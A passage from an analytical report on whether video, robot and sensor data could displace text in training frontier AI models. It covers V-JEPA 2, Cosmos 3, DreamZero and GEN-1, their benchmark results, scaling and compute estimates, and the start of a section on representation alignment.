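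Larger models could reverse this. If a model with 1 billion active parameters does best with 30% visual data, then under Tong and colleagues' law for mixtures of experts, one with 60 billion would do best with about 63%. There is enough online video for that. Under Khandelwal and colleagues' law, the share would stay at 30%. Training models with tens of billions of active parameters could show which law is more accurate, and the large developers may already know.

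The visual share of pretraining compute would be about the same as the visual share of tokens, since a visual token takes as much arithmetic as a text token in these models. None of the experiments included reinforcement learning in text. Adding it would lower the visual share of all training compute.

Visual data probably contains less new information than its token count suggests. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a second pass over the same images was worth 63% as much as fresh data, a third pass 23% and a fifth only 3%, whereas text can be used for about four passes with little loss. Near-identical video frames may well lose value in the same way.

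The last measure is which data gives the system its most valued abilities, and the evidence favours text. Removing the images made almost no difference to scores on the general language tests, which included mathematics and programming, while adding text improved image generation. But apart from navigation, the researchers tested their models only on text and still pictures. They didn't test whether the models could predict how a stack of boxes will fall or how a cloth will fold, the kind of ability most likely to come mainly from video.

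## How capable are models trained mainly on video?

The best models trained mainly on video can guide a robot arm, guess what a cook will do next and generate footage that looks real. None of them rivals GPT-6 Astra at programming or mathematics. The two main kinds are models that generate future frames and models that predict only a summary of the missing part of a video.

### Generating the next frame

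Most frame generators, like Tong and colleagues' model, start from noise and use the earlier frames as a guide. If the training data also records what someone did between frames, such as pressing a key, the model can learn how actions change the scene. A user can then steer the model by pressing keys. After each key press, the model generates the next frame, then uses it along with the earlier frames to generate the one after.

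Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, creates a scene from a text prompt, renders it at 24 frames a second, and lets a user walk around in it. The scene stays consistent for a few minutes. Mistakes can build up because the model bases new frames on its own earlier output.

### Predicting a summary

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Its best-known video model is Meta's V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) introduced in a paper of the same name. During training, software cuts a clip into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep, and hides many of them. An encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers. A second encoder processes the whole clip, and a predictor tries to work out the second encoder's numbers for the hidden blocks:

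loss = average over hidden blocks of |P(E(visible blocks), position) − Ē(whole clip)|

Here E is the first encoder, P is the predictor and Ē is the second encoder. The encoders can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each blade of grass in a field.

But the encoders could also leave out everything. If both gave the same numbers for every clip, the predictor would always be right and the model would have learned nothing, a failure researchers call collapse. To prevent it, Meta doesn't train the second encoder directly but sets its parameters to a slow-moving average of the first one's, so training can't improve the score by quickly making the second encoder's output constant.

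This works in practice, but no proof guarantees it, as Kuhn, Maes and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeVJEPA*. Their model has only one encoder. It learns to give similar numbers to a full clip and to smaller crops of the same clip, which on its own would encourage collapse. They therefore add a penalty:

loss = mismatch between crops and full clip + 0.02 × penalty

To calculate the penalty, software projects the results for a batch of clips onto random directions and checks whether the values along each direction form a standard bell curve. If every clip produced the same results, the values along each direction would be identical and the penalty would be large.

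### A million hours of video

Meta trained V-JEPA 2, which has up to 1 billion parameters, on more than a million hours of internet video without captions. One YouTube collection accounts for over 90% of the hours, but Meta drew only 19% of the training samples from it. Another 25% of the samples were still images, which the model processed as motionless videos.

Meta selected YouTube scenes that resembled those in four existing datasets of human activities. The model never saw the datasets' labels in pretraining, but its videos still lean towards things people had already chosen to label.

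Assran and colleagues tested what the encoder had learned by freezing it and training a small classifier on its output. On Something-Something v2, a test of recognising movements, V-JEPA 2 scored 77.3%, while SigLIP 2, the language-trained image encoder that Tong and colleagues used, scored 49.9%. The gap may have more to do with motion than with language, because SigLIP 2 was trained on still images. InternVideo2 is a fairer comparison because it is a video encoder that was also trained on text, and it scored 69.7%. On ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, SigLIP 2 scored slightly higher than V-JEPA 2, at 88.0% to 85.1%.

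V-JEPA 2 was also better at predicting what someone in a kitchen would do one second later than PlausiVL, a system built on a large language model with eight times as many parameters. The right action was among V-JEPA 2's top five predictions 39.7% of the time, averaged over the kinds of action, compared with 27.6% for PlausiVL. V-JEPA 2's accuracy fell when it had to predict further ahead.

Adding more video helped only modestly. When Meta expanded the training set from 2 million to 22 million videos, average accuracy on six recognition tests rose by one point. Making the model about three times as large added 1.5 points.

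### A robot arm and 62 hours of practice

LeCun wants a world model to help an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", as O'Brien (2026) reports in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*. V-JEPA 2 couldn't do this at first, because it had never received an action as input. To add this ability, Meta kept the video encoder frozen and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, including failed attempts. The predictor takes a summary of the current frame and a movement of the robot's hand, and predicts the summary of the next frame.

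The system plans much as Tong and colleagues' navigation model does, by comparing the predicted results of possible actions with a photograph of the goal. But it compares summaries instead of generated frames, so the software looks for the actions a that minimise

distance(a) = |P(a, current state) − E(goal photograph)|

It tries 800 random candidates, draws new ones similar to the best, and repeats this for ten rounds. The robot makes one movement of up to about 13 centimetres, takes a new picture and plans again.

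Meta tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. Across both, it grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%. It picked up and placed the cup in 80% of attempts and the box in 65%. The table compares its results in one of the laboratories with those of Cosmos, a frame generator from the chip company NVIDIA, and Octo, a controller that learned to imitate more than a million robot recordings. Meta had further trained both models on recordings from the same robot dataset.

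| Task, ten attempts each | V-JEPA 2 | Cosmos (2025) | Octo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 0% | 10% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 0% | 10% |
| Pick up and place a box | 50% | 0% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping it, but the researchers had divided the longer task into steps by supplying two extra photographs, one of the hand holding the object and one of the object near its destination. They had also manually tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well.

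Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates, which made it about 150 times faster per candidate. Cosmos had seven times as many parameters and had trained on 20 million hours of video, so a lack of parameters or video doesn't explain why it did worse.

Pascale Fung of AMI, LeCun's company, claimed more broadly in a talk that JEPA has a natural structural advantage over generative world models, according to *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* from the Chinese outlet 雷峰网 (Leiphone). The robot test supports this for planning, at least against a 2025 generator that could evaluate only 80 candidates per round. A second piece of evidence is a study, cited in the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), which found that learning to predict, rather than to reconstruct the input, makes a video model's internal representations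 useful for choosing actions.

### What came after V-JEPA 2

Meta published a successor, *V-JEPA 2.1*, in March 2026. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) found that the earlier model kept little information about where things were, because its training score depended only on the hidden blocks and did not reward the encoder for describing each visible block accurately. They scored the visible blocks too, doubled the largest model to 2 billion parameters and raised the number of still images from 1 million to 142 million. Each training batch contained 2,304 images and 128 clips of 16 frames, so the model saw slightly more still images than video frames.

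With these and other changes, the model's typical error in estimating depth fell by more than half. On the robot arm, it grasped the cup in 70% of attempts, compared with 60% for V-JEPA 2 with the same planning settings. When it planned eight steps ahead, it succeeded in 80%. With ten attempts per setting, these gains are only one or two extra successes. The success rate for picking up and placing the cup stayed at 80%, and most of the remaining failures came from closing or opening the gripper at the wrong moment.

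AMI's researchers have concentrated on reducing the compute needed to train on video. Three of LeVJEPA's seven authors, including LeCun, work there, and the team has released its code and models. LeVJEPA matched or beat V-JEPA 2 with 5.6 to 20.8 times less compute when both trained on the same small dataset. Much of the reduction comes from discarding 95% of each clip's tokens at random, which also improved the results, evidently because video is so repetitive. In one test, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 33.9% with all the tokens to 47.6% with 5% of them.

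Kuhn and colleagues also trained an image model on separate frames from the same videos, using the same compute. LeVJEPA was nearly twice as accurate at recognising movements and only a little worse at recognising objects. This is good evidence that models learn something from video that they don't learn from separate frames. But the models had at most a few hundred million parameters.

AMI hasn't announced a product. Its head of world models, Michael Rabbat, said in September 2026 that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article.

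### Learning Minecraft from recordings

Frame generators have also had success in Minecraft. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, which first learns from recordings to predict how the game responds to a player's actions. An agent then practises inside the generated game by reinforcement learning, without playing the real one. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded play, and it used a hundredth as much data as VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that a previous version of Dreamer had also found diamonds, but it learned by playing the real game for up to 100 million steps.

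The same study directly compares video and language. The researchers trained agents to imitate human players, starting either from Dreamer 4's internal representations or from Gemma 3, a Google model trained on text and images. Dreamer 4's representations worked better. This is a narrow test, since Dreamer 4 had already learned from Minecraft, whereas Gemma 3 is a general model.

Dreamer 4 has 2 billion parameters and generates each frame from the previous 192, which is a little under ten seconds of play, while experienced players take about 20 minutes to obtain a diamond. Such a short memory suits Minecraft because much of what matters, including the player's tools, stays visible on the screen, whereas a robot in a kitchen has to remember what is in the closed cupboards.

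### Can a video generator solve puzzles?

Language models can do many tasks they weren't trained for. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that video generators are starting to do the same. The researchers gave Google's Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction, such as to trace a path through a maze, and judged the eight-second video it produced. Veo 3 did clearly better than Veo 2, which Google had released months earlier.

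It is hard to tell how much of this the video model did itself. A language model rewrites the prompt before Veo generates anything, and the researchers acknowledge that the language model probably solved some of the tasks. They treated the two models as a single system.

An independent study, *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025), found more mixed results. Experts wrote the prompts, and Veo 3 made six videos for each. It could often find the right object and keep its appearance steady, but it failed when the object was small, partly hidden or surrounded by clutter. Most of the video generators in the study couldn't reliably keep the camera still when instructed to.

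### Cosmos 3 and its language half

In June 2026, NVIDIA released a much larger system, described in *Cosmos 3* (2026). The model has two halves. One reads text, images and video and writes answers one token at a time. The other generates images, video, sound and actions from noise, and can draw on everything the first half has processed. The largest released version, Super, has 64 billion parameters, divided equally between the halves. Nano, a smaller version, has 16 billion.

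NVIDIA trained the generating half on 348 million video clips and 767 million images, selected from 3 billion videos and 7.8 billion images. About 139 million of the clips had usable sound. NVIDIA then added 61,300 hours of video paired with action data. Two-thirds of those hours show people using their hands, filmed by head-mounted cameras, and only 8.7% show robots.

By token count, the generating half was trained overwhelmingly on non-text data. In pretraining, Nano processed 31 trillion tokens, nearly as many as DeepSeek-V4, and Super processed 17.9 trillion. But each video token covers very little footage. At 480p resolution and 24 frames a second, NVIDIA's settings produce about 2,340 tokens per second of video, nine times the 256 used in the earlier comparisons. If Super had trained only on such video, its 17.9 trillion tokens would represent about 2.1 million hours.

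Even so, the generating half started as a copy of the language half, which started from Qwen3-VL, an Alibaba model trained on text and images. NVIDIA also used another version of Qwen3-VL to write a detailed structured caption for every image and clip, and withheld the text from only 10% of the examples.

Super is competitive with the best video generators. On NVIDIA's summary scores, it got 80.0 for making video from text, against 79.1 for Google's Veo 3.1, and 82.8 against 82.6 for animating a picture. These margins are small, and the scores are weak evidence of whether the model could plan with the video it generates.

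World Labs, Fei-Fei Li's company, also includes language from the start. Its *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model pretrained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data. The model can generate up to a minute of video along a chosen camera path and reconstruct real places in 3D from photographs.

| Model | Where language enters |
|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 and 2.1 | Not in pretraining |
| LeVJEPA | Not in pretraining |
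| Dreamer 4 | Not in predicting the game |
| Genie 3 | Text prompts |
| Veo 3 | Text prompts, and a language model that rewrites them |
| Cosmos 3 | Starting parameters, captions and text prompts |
| Atlas | Text in pretraining, and text prompts |

The models that learned without language are the small ones. They can't follow instructions or answer questions by themselves, so people still need language to use most of what they have learned. For example, Meta connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model so that it could answer questions about videos. The combined system scored 84.0% on PerceptionTest, the best result at the time for a system with about 8 billion parameters.

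### Would the ball go through the brick?

Developmental psychologists test what babies know about physics by showing them possible and impossible events. If a baby looks longer at a ball that seems to pass through a wall, the baby probably expected it to stop. Researchers have adapted this method, called violation of expectation, for video models, measuring a model's "surprise" by how badly it predicts the next part of the video. As *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains, this assumes that a model whose predictions follow real physics will make smaller errors on possible events than on impossible ones.

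*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is such a test, built from realistic computer-generated scenes. Each scene has four versions. In one example, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick on it, then either changes course or keeps going. The ball can keep going only if there is no brick. Because each outcome is right in one setting and wrong in the other, a model can't beat the 50% expected from guessing just by learning that one kind of motion looks strange.

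| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos (2025) | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.8% | 53.2% |

On the original test, which has simpler scenes, V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos far outperformed Gemini. V-JEPA had trained on only 2 million videos, with no text and no pretrained image encoder, according to *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024). A model can therefore learn some basic expectations about objects without language. But Gemini faced a harder task because it had to judge each video separately, while researchers can compare a video model's prediction errors on two nearly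 identical clips.

The difference almost disappears on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA 2 got only one more video right than Gemini 2.5 Flash on the held-out set of 344. Both models scored barely above chance, while people are right more than 90% of the time.

One likely reason is memory. Every scene in IntPhys 2 hides an object for a while, often because the camera turns away, and V-JEPA 2 has to retain what the object was and where it was. Models that process only 16 frames at a time must either skip frames or lose the start of the clip. In *IntPhys* (2018), both people and models made more mistakes when the impossible part happened out of sight. So a low score on IntPhys 2 doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned no physics.

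All these scores are from 2025, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are far behind the language-first systems of late 2026. We can't infer from the low scores how GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 would do.

In a more recent and different kind of test, NVIDIA compared Cosmos 3 Super with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on questions about physical scenes. Gemini was ahead on general questions, 77.5 to 73.7, and the two were almost level on robotics, at 58.2 and 57.8. Cosmos was ahead on factories, warehouses and traffic, 62.6 to 58.6, and far ahead on driving, 79.3 to 47.2.

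Cosmos 3's language half answers the questions, so those results probably don't come from the 348 million clips, which trained the generating half. The language half doesn't receive information from the generating half, and NVIDIA froze it while the generating half was learning from the clips. Cosmos 3's advantage on driving more likely comes from the extra training its language half received, which included over a million driving videos with written explanations of the driver's decisions.

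### Far less compute than a language model

Video models might be weaker simply because developers have spent less on them. Meta estimated that training its largest V-JEPA 2 model on long, high-resolution clips throughout would take about 60 years on a single A100 chip. By using short, low-resolution clips for most of the training, it cut this by a factor of 8.4, to about seven years. An A100 performs at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the total was no more than

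7.1 years × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 7 × 10²² operations

Grok 4 took about 7,000 times as many.

Cosmos 3 was a much bigger project. The 6ND rule gives about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for the 32 billion parameters in Super's generating half and the 19.8 trillion tokens from its two main training stages. That is a little under a hundredth of Grok 4's total. The real figure may be a few times higher, because the rule omits the computation that relates tokens to one another, which is considerable in long video sequences. The estimate also excludes the compute that Alibaba had already used to train Qwen3-VL.

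V-JEPA 2 might do much better on IntPhys 2 if it had trained with as much compute as Grok 4. But Meta's results give little reason to expect that more footage alone would be enough, since training on eleven times as many videos raised the model's average recognition score by only one point. Using clips longer than 16 seconds didn't raise that score further, although a model that has to remember hidden objects may well need longer clips.

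## Will robots shift training toward sensor and action data?

A model that controls a robot needs training data showing which movements produce which results. Web pages and ordinary video rarely record that information, so robotics companies are collecting it themselves. This data could change what frontier systems mainly learn from, but only if companies collect an enormous amount of it and developers use it to train their general models as well as separate robot controllers.

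### Three ways to clear a table

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot controller built on a model already trained on images and text. Physical Intelligence trained its early VLA π0, which can clear tables, on a combination of internet images and text, open robot datasets and its own recordings from eight kinds of robot. At each step, a VLA takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "clear the table". The part inherited from the vision-language model turns the images and instruction into lists of numbers, and an added part, the action expert, turns those numbers into a short series of movements. The robot carries out the movements, takes new pictures and repeats the process.

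The inherited part of the model was trained on many captioned photos of plates and rubbish, so it can identify what belongs in the dish bin. But captions seldom describe how to grip a plate, so the controller has to learn that from robot recordings. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that training scores a vision-language-action model only on its actions.

A world-action model (WAM) starts from a video generator instead. NVIDIA's DreamZero, introduced in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), is built on Wan 2.1, an Alibaba video generator with 14 billion parameters. Told to clear the table, DreamZero generates a short video of the robot's arm picking up a plate, along with the movements that would make the video come true. Leaving out the robot's joint readings, the probability it learns is

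p(video, actions | past frames, instruction) = p(video | past frames, instruction) × p(actions | past frames, video)

The first factor covers what clearing the table should look like, which Wan could already generate to some extent. The second covers which movements would bring that about, which the model has to learn from robot recordings. DreamZero learns both in one network and plans 1.6 seconds at a time. After each batch of movements, real camera frames replace the generated ones, so errors in the video don't accumulate. Most of DreamZero's failures came from errors in the generated video. If the video showed the arm reaching for the wrong place, the robot reached there.

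Other developers generate video and robot commands in separate steps. In *Large Video Planner Enables Generalizable Robot Control* (2025), a robot told to open a door generates a video of a hand twisting the handle, and other software then converts the hand's motion into commands for a gripper or a five-fingered robot hand. Yilun Du's group at Harvard also trained its robot model on internet video. "Language didn't teach us how to interact in the physical world," Du says in John (2026), *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination*. The article describes robots ripping tape and wiping a table but gives no success rates.

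The robotics company Generalist uses neither starting point. According to Generalist (2026), about 99% of the parameters in its model GEN-1 are trained from scratch on more than half a million hours of recordings from people who wore low-cost devices while doing everyday and industrial work. To clear tables, for example, GEN-1 would first learn to predict the wearers' movements across all these activities, then train on about an hour of data from a robot clearing tables. Its pretraining includes no robot data, so it would have to adapt to both the task and the robot's body using that hour of data.

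Generalist calls both vision-language training and video a "crutch" for a field that was short of robot data. But its newer model, GEN-1.5, still takes language as an input alongside video and other sensor data.

### Language-based and video-based controllers compared

The result most favourable to video comes from NVIDIA's test of its own model, DreamZero. To collect training data, operators remotely controlled a two-armed robot for about 500 hours in homes, restaurants, offices and other places. NVIDIA then tested the model in new places with new objects, on ten tasks that were in the training data and ten that were not, such as ironing and untying shoelaces. Two VLAs, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, did less than half as well as DreamZero, even though they had trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots before training on the same 500 hours. Versions of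 these VLAs that started from vision-language models without the earlier robot data scored close to zero.

*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller gap between a VLA and a WAM. It trained both on the same robot data, about 350 hours, and the same 1,850 hours of first-person video of people's hands. After further training on a simulated kitchen, the WAM succeeded in only about four more of 240 attempts than the VLA.

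*OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenWAM-α, a WAM trained on roughly 6,400 hours of human and robot data. OpenWAM-α beat π0.5 on real robots, but the two models had different training data. The best VLA beat the best WAM in LIBERO-Plus, a simulated test that varies conditions such as lighting and camera position.

In the table, the DreamZero rows give average task progress, which includes credit for partly finished tasks, and the others give success rates.

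| Test | Robot data | VLA | WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamZero, ten familiar tasks | Same 500 hours, plus thousands more for the VLA | 27.4% | 62.2% |
| DreamZero, ten new tasks | As above | 16.3% | 39.5% |
| EgoStudy, simulated kitchen | Same for both | 43.8% | 45.4% |
| OpenWAM-α, six single-arm tasks | Different | 55.0% | 82.5% |
| OpenWAM-α, 18 two-armed tasks | Different | 12.8% | 24.4% |
| LIBERO-Plus, best of each kind | Different | 89.0% | 83.4% |

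Video seems to help most when a robot has had little practice at the exact task. When NVIDIA gave every model another 40 hours of table-clearing data, DreamZero and the VLAs with earlier robot training did about equally well at sorting rubbish and dishes into two bins. They also did about equally well at folding shirts, but DreamZero was clearly better at packing fruit.

Wang and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from their simulations, where WAMs did better under familiar conditions and VLAs did better when conditions changed. The type of change may explain some of the disagreement. A new kitchen probably resembles something in Wan's training videos, whereas a moved camera or a noisy image directly disrupts a model that predicts pixels. OpenWAM-α scored only 33.8% with a moved camera and 39.8% with a noisy image, against 97.0% with changed lighting. Wang and colleagues also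 blame a lack of varied single-arm recordings, and they think enough good data could fix the weaknesses of either kind of model.

The starting model's other training may matter as much as the choice between language and video. *GroundingPI* (2026) attached the same action expert to several starting models and gave each the same robot data. The study's own model, which had trained heavily on locating objects in images, did best in five of six simulated settings. A bigger language-based model doesn't reliably help. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) compared three starting models on real robots, and only PaliGemma2 ever folded a shirt, although Gemma 4 did well on more structured tasks.

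The two families are also merging. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) applies the same training recipe to either kind of starting model. The recipe trains the controller to predict a summary of the future scene, so the robot doesn't need to generate video.

### 99% success with an hour of robot data

GEN-1's results are the best evidence that a controller doesn't need a language or video model as its base. Generalist compared GEN-1 with its previous model, GEN-0, and with a version of GEN-0 without pretraining.

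| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Each GEN-1 result used about an hour of robot data. The models in the first two columns differ in pretraining, so the difference between their results shows how much the wearable recordings contributed. The step from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to interpret, because Generalist also added reinforcement learning, human guidance and new methods for running the model. Generalist hasn't compared GEN-1's success rates with those of a VLA or WAM on the same tasks, but it did time box folding, which took GEN-1 about 12 seconds and π0 about 34.

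These are repetitive jobs at a fixed station, and Generalist says other tasks it tried fell short of 99%. A household robot has to handle conditions that change from day to day, such as what is on the table each night.

GEN-1.5, released in August 2026, needs even less practice. In Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the model received one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds and attempted the task with no further training. It succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or unzipping a pouch. With five minutes of data and ten training steps per task, the average rose to 83%.

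### Does more robot data keep helping?

A scaling law for robots would let a company work out how much data to buy. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports one of the form

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where L is the error in predicting the next action after training on a given set of tasks, D is the amount of pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants fitted to those tasks. If α were 0.1, for example, ten times as much data would cut the error by 21%. The law held only for large enough models. Those with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept getting better.

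Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of human recordings alone by keeping the robot data fixed and increasing the first-person video from about 18 hours to 1,850. The error in predicting how a real robot's wrist would move fell by 20.2% for the VLA and 18.8% for the WAM. Success rates in the simulated kitchen rose by 5.5 percentage points for the VLA and 5.8 for the WAM. But predictions of finger positions and wrist rotation didn't consistently improve. Yuan and colleagues suspect this is because human and robot hands are too different and the software that estimates finger positions from video makes too many small errors.

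Generalist may avoid much of this problem because at least some of its human recordings come from people using a pair of handheld grippers. Such a gripper moves more like a robot's hand than bare fingers do, and sensors can record its position directly. But someone has to hand out the devices, so the billions of hours of video already online can't be used in the same way.

Generalist and NVIDIA both found that variety in robot data matters a great deal, so hours alone are a poor measure of how useful a dataset is for training. In NVIDIA's test, a smaller training run of DreamZero reached 50% task progress with 500 hours of varied data and 33% with 500 hours of repetitive data.

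### Half a million hours next to a text corpus

Even the largest robot datasets are small compared with those used to train language models. Two entries in the table below, LingBot-VA and Being-H0.7, come from NVIDIA's review of the field, *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*. LingBot-VA is a WAM from China's Ant Group, and Being-H0.7 learned from 200,000 hours of first-person human video and 15,000 hours of robot data. The entries for the open datasets, AgiBotWorld-Beta, DROID and RoboCOIN, come from Wang and colleagues and describe the data before cleaning.

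| Training data | Hours | Billion tokens at 30 per second | Billion tokens at 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamZero's robot recordings | 500 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Three open real-robot datasets | 4,500 | 0.5 | 4 |
| LingBot-VA | 16,000 | 1.7 | 15 |
| Being-H0.7 | 215,000 | 23 | 198 |
| GEN-1 | 500,000 | 54 | 461 |
| DeepSeek-V4's text | – | 33,000 | 33,000 |

At one frame a second, GEN-1's recordings come to between 0.2% and 1.4% of DeepSeek-V4's text, but a robot needs more frames than that. NVIDIA estimates that DreamZero uses about 8,000 tokens for 6.6 seconds of training data, or roughly 1,200 per second. At that rate, GEN-1's half a million hours would be a little over 2 trillion tokens, still only about 7% of DeepSeek-V4's text. Nearly all of those tokens would be video. A 6.6-second sequence contains 192 movements, which would make up about 2% of its tokens if each took one.

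Robot training also uses little compute. NVIDIA estimates that turning the video generator Wan into the robot model DreamZero took about 9 × 10²¹ operations, around 1/55,000 of what Grok 4 took. Adding an estimate for training a video generator of Wan's size brings the total to about 5 × 10²², or 1/10,000 of Grok 4's.

Generalist's data grew from 270,000 hours in November 2025 to more than 500,000 in April 2026, or about 10,000 new hours a week. At 256 tokens per second, matching DeepSeek-V4's text would take about 36 million hours of data. Generalist would need more than 60 years to collect that much at a steady 10,000 hours a week, but only about three years from April 2026 if its collection keeps growing by 85% every five months. Both patterns fit the two published totals.

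Generalist's announcements don't include a cost per hour of data, but if each hour cost $20, mostly for the wearer's time, 36 million hours would cost about $720 million. A large AI company could afford that if it expected the data to be worth it. Collecting data by remotely controlling robots costs more per useful hour, because each operator also needs a robot and usually works more slowly than a person using their own hands.

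Cars can collect data far faster, because customers buy the sensors and do the driving. Suppose a carmaker records an hour a day from each of a million cars with eight cameras. It would collect 8 million hours of video a day. At 256 tokens per second of video, that would match the amount of text used to train DeepSeek-V4 in under five days. At 30 tokens per second, it would take about 38 days. Tesla, which trains its driving software on video from customers' cars, has a fleet of several million. But the eight cameras overlap, most journeys are uneventful, and driving video doesn't show how to pick up a plate. A carmaker would probably discard nearly all the video and keep the rare near misses and unusual junctions.

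### One general model, or a controller that takes orders?

Developers currently use most robot data to train specialised models. Google builds a separate family of robot models, Gemini Robotics, from its general Gemini models. Tesla's driving software is also specialised. NVIDIA is pursuing several approaches. GR00T is a vision-language-action model, DreamZero is a world action model, and the much larger Cosmos 3 also generates actions.

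Chinese developers are just as divided. Ant Group's LingBot-VA starts from video, while Xiaomi has built vision-language-action models (VLAs). Being-H0.7 combines language-based parts with predictions of future scenes. Much of this work, in both China and the United States, builds on Alibaba's Wan video models and Qwen vision-language models. These projects adapt a general model for robots, but none of them uses the robot data to train a general-purpose flagship model.

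There are good technical reasons for the split. A robot that needs to react to a falling cup can't wait a minute for a frontier model to reason. DreamZero at first took 5.7 seconds on one chip to plan 1.6 seconds of movement, and NVIDIA needed faster chips and a series of shortcuts to cut this to 0.15 seconds. Frontier models are usually much larger than DreamZero. Training on movements can also make a vision-language model lose some of what it learned about words and images, so several VLA developers prevent the action expert's training from altering the language part. A company that earns its money from programming and office work has little reason to take that risk with its flagship model.

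A language model can also direct a controller without having learned to move anything. In Physical Intelligence's π0.7, as NVIDIA describes it, one component breaks an instruction into subtasks, a world model generates a picture of each desired result, and an action expert tries to match the picture. Such a system needs to point to locations in a scene, and general models are already fairly good at this. On RefSpatial, a test of finding described locations and free spaces in a scene, *GroundingPI* reports 85.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 75.5% for its own specialised model. The specialised model scored higher on a similar test, 73.8% to 65.7%.

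One argument for using a single model is that a controller has to understand the situation it acts in. A robot that clears the table should leave the half-finished jigsaw alone, and a separate planner might leave that out of its instructions. Research systems such as Motus and BagelVLA already combine language, video and action in one network. NVIDIA's review predicts that hybrids of VLAs and WAMs will prevail, and gives the cost of compute as the main reason there are so few all-in-one models. But even combining everything in one model wouldn't make robot data the majority of the training data. If a developer added all of GEN-1's recordings to 33 trillion text tokens, the mix would still be at least 93% text.

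Robot data could dominate general training only if it made general models better at something customers want besides moving robots. The studies above test robots on robot tasks, so they don't show whether training on half a million hours of handling objects makes a model better at engineering, chemistry or planning a building site. A developer could find out by training two otherwise identical general models, one with the recordings and one without. If the gain were large, developers that now train mainly on text would have a reason to buy or collect such data on a scale that robotics companies can't afford.

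Robots would also have to become common. Even with one camera each, a million robots working eight hours a day would record 8 million hours daily, enough to end the shortage of robot data within a week. Most of those hours would show the same shirts, boxes and plates, so developers would still need to find the small part that teaches a model something new. Until robots are that widespread, robot data will probably make up a modest share of the training data for general models and most of the training data for fast controllers used alongside them.

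## Do models trained without text form concepts that people recognise?

V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of video without captions, and Meta could still use it to make a robot arm pick up a cup. The model's calculations for different cups must have something in common, but it is harder to tell whether this matches what people mean by "cup". Researchers mostly study this by comparing which things two models represent as similar, or by comparing what a model represents as similar with what people judge to be similar. The degree of agreement is called representation alignment.

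People can easily read too much into such agreement. In the earlier example of the diamond in the vault, a video model might place footage of a diamond close to footage of other jewels, much as a text model places the word "diamond" close to "ring". The two models would then have similar neighbourhoods. The video model might also have an internal pattern that appears whenever a diamond is in view. If someone found and labelled that pattern, the model and people would share a named concept. Or the model might represent the fact that somebody has stolen the diamond, even while the camera still shows it. The vault's owner needs this last ability, but researchers have studied it least.

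### Counting shared neighbours

A model turns each input into a list of numbers, often a thousand or more. Two models' lists can differ in length, and a number in one model's list has no meaning in the other's, so comparing the lists directly is useless. But we can compare which inputs end up close together. The usual method takes a set of photographs with captions, gives the photographs to a vision model and the captions to a text model, and finds each item's k nearest neighbours in each model. The score is

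score = average over all items of (neighbours in common / k)

Here is an invented example with six items and k = 2.

| Item | Nearest two in the vision model | Nearest two in the text model | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | ice cube, ring | ring, watch | 1 of 2 |
| Ring | watch, diamond | diamond, watch | 2 of 2 |
| Watch | ring, diamond | ring, diamond | 2 of 2 |
| Ice cube | diamond, snowball | snowball, lemonade | 1 of 2 |
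| Snowball | ice cube, diamond | ice cube, lemonade | 1 of 2 |
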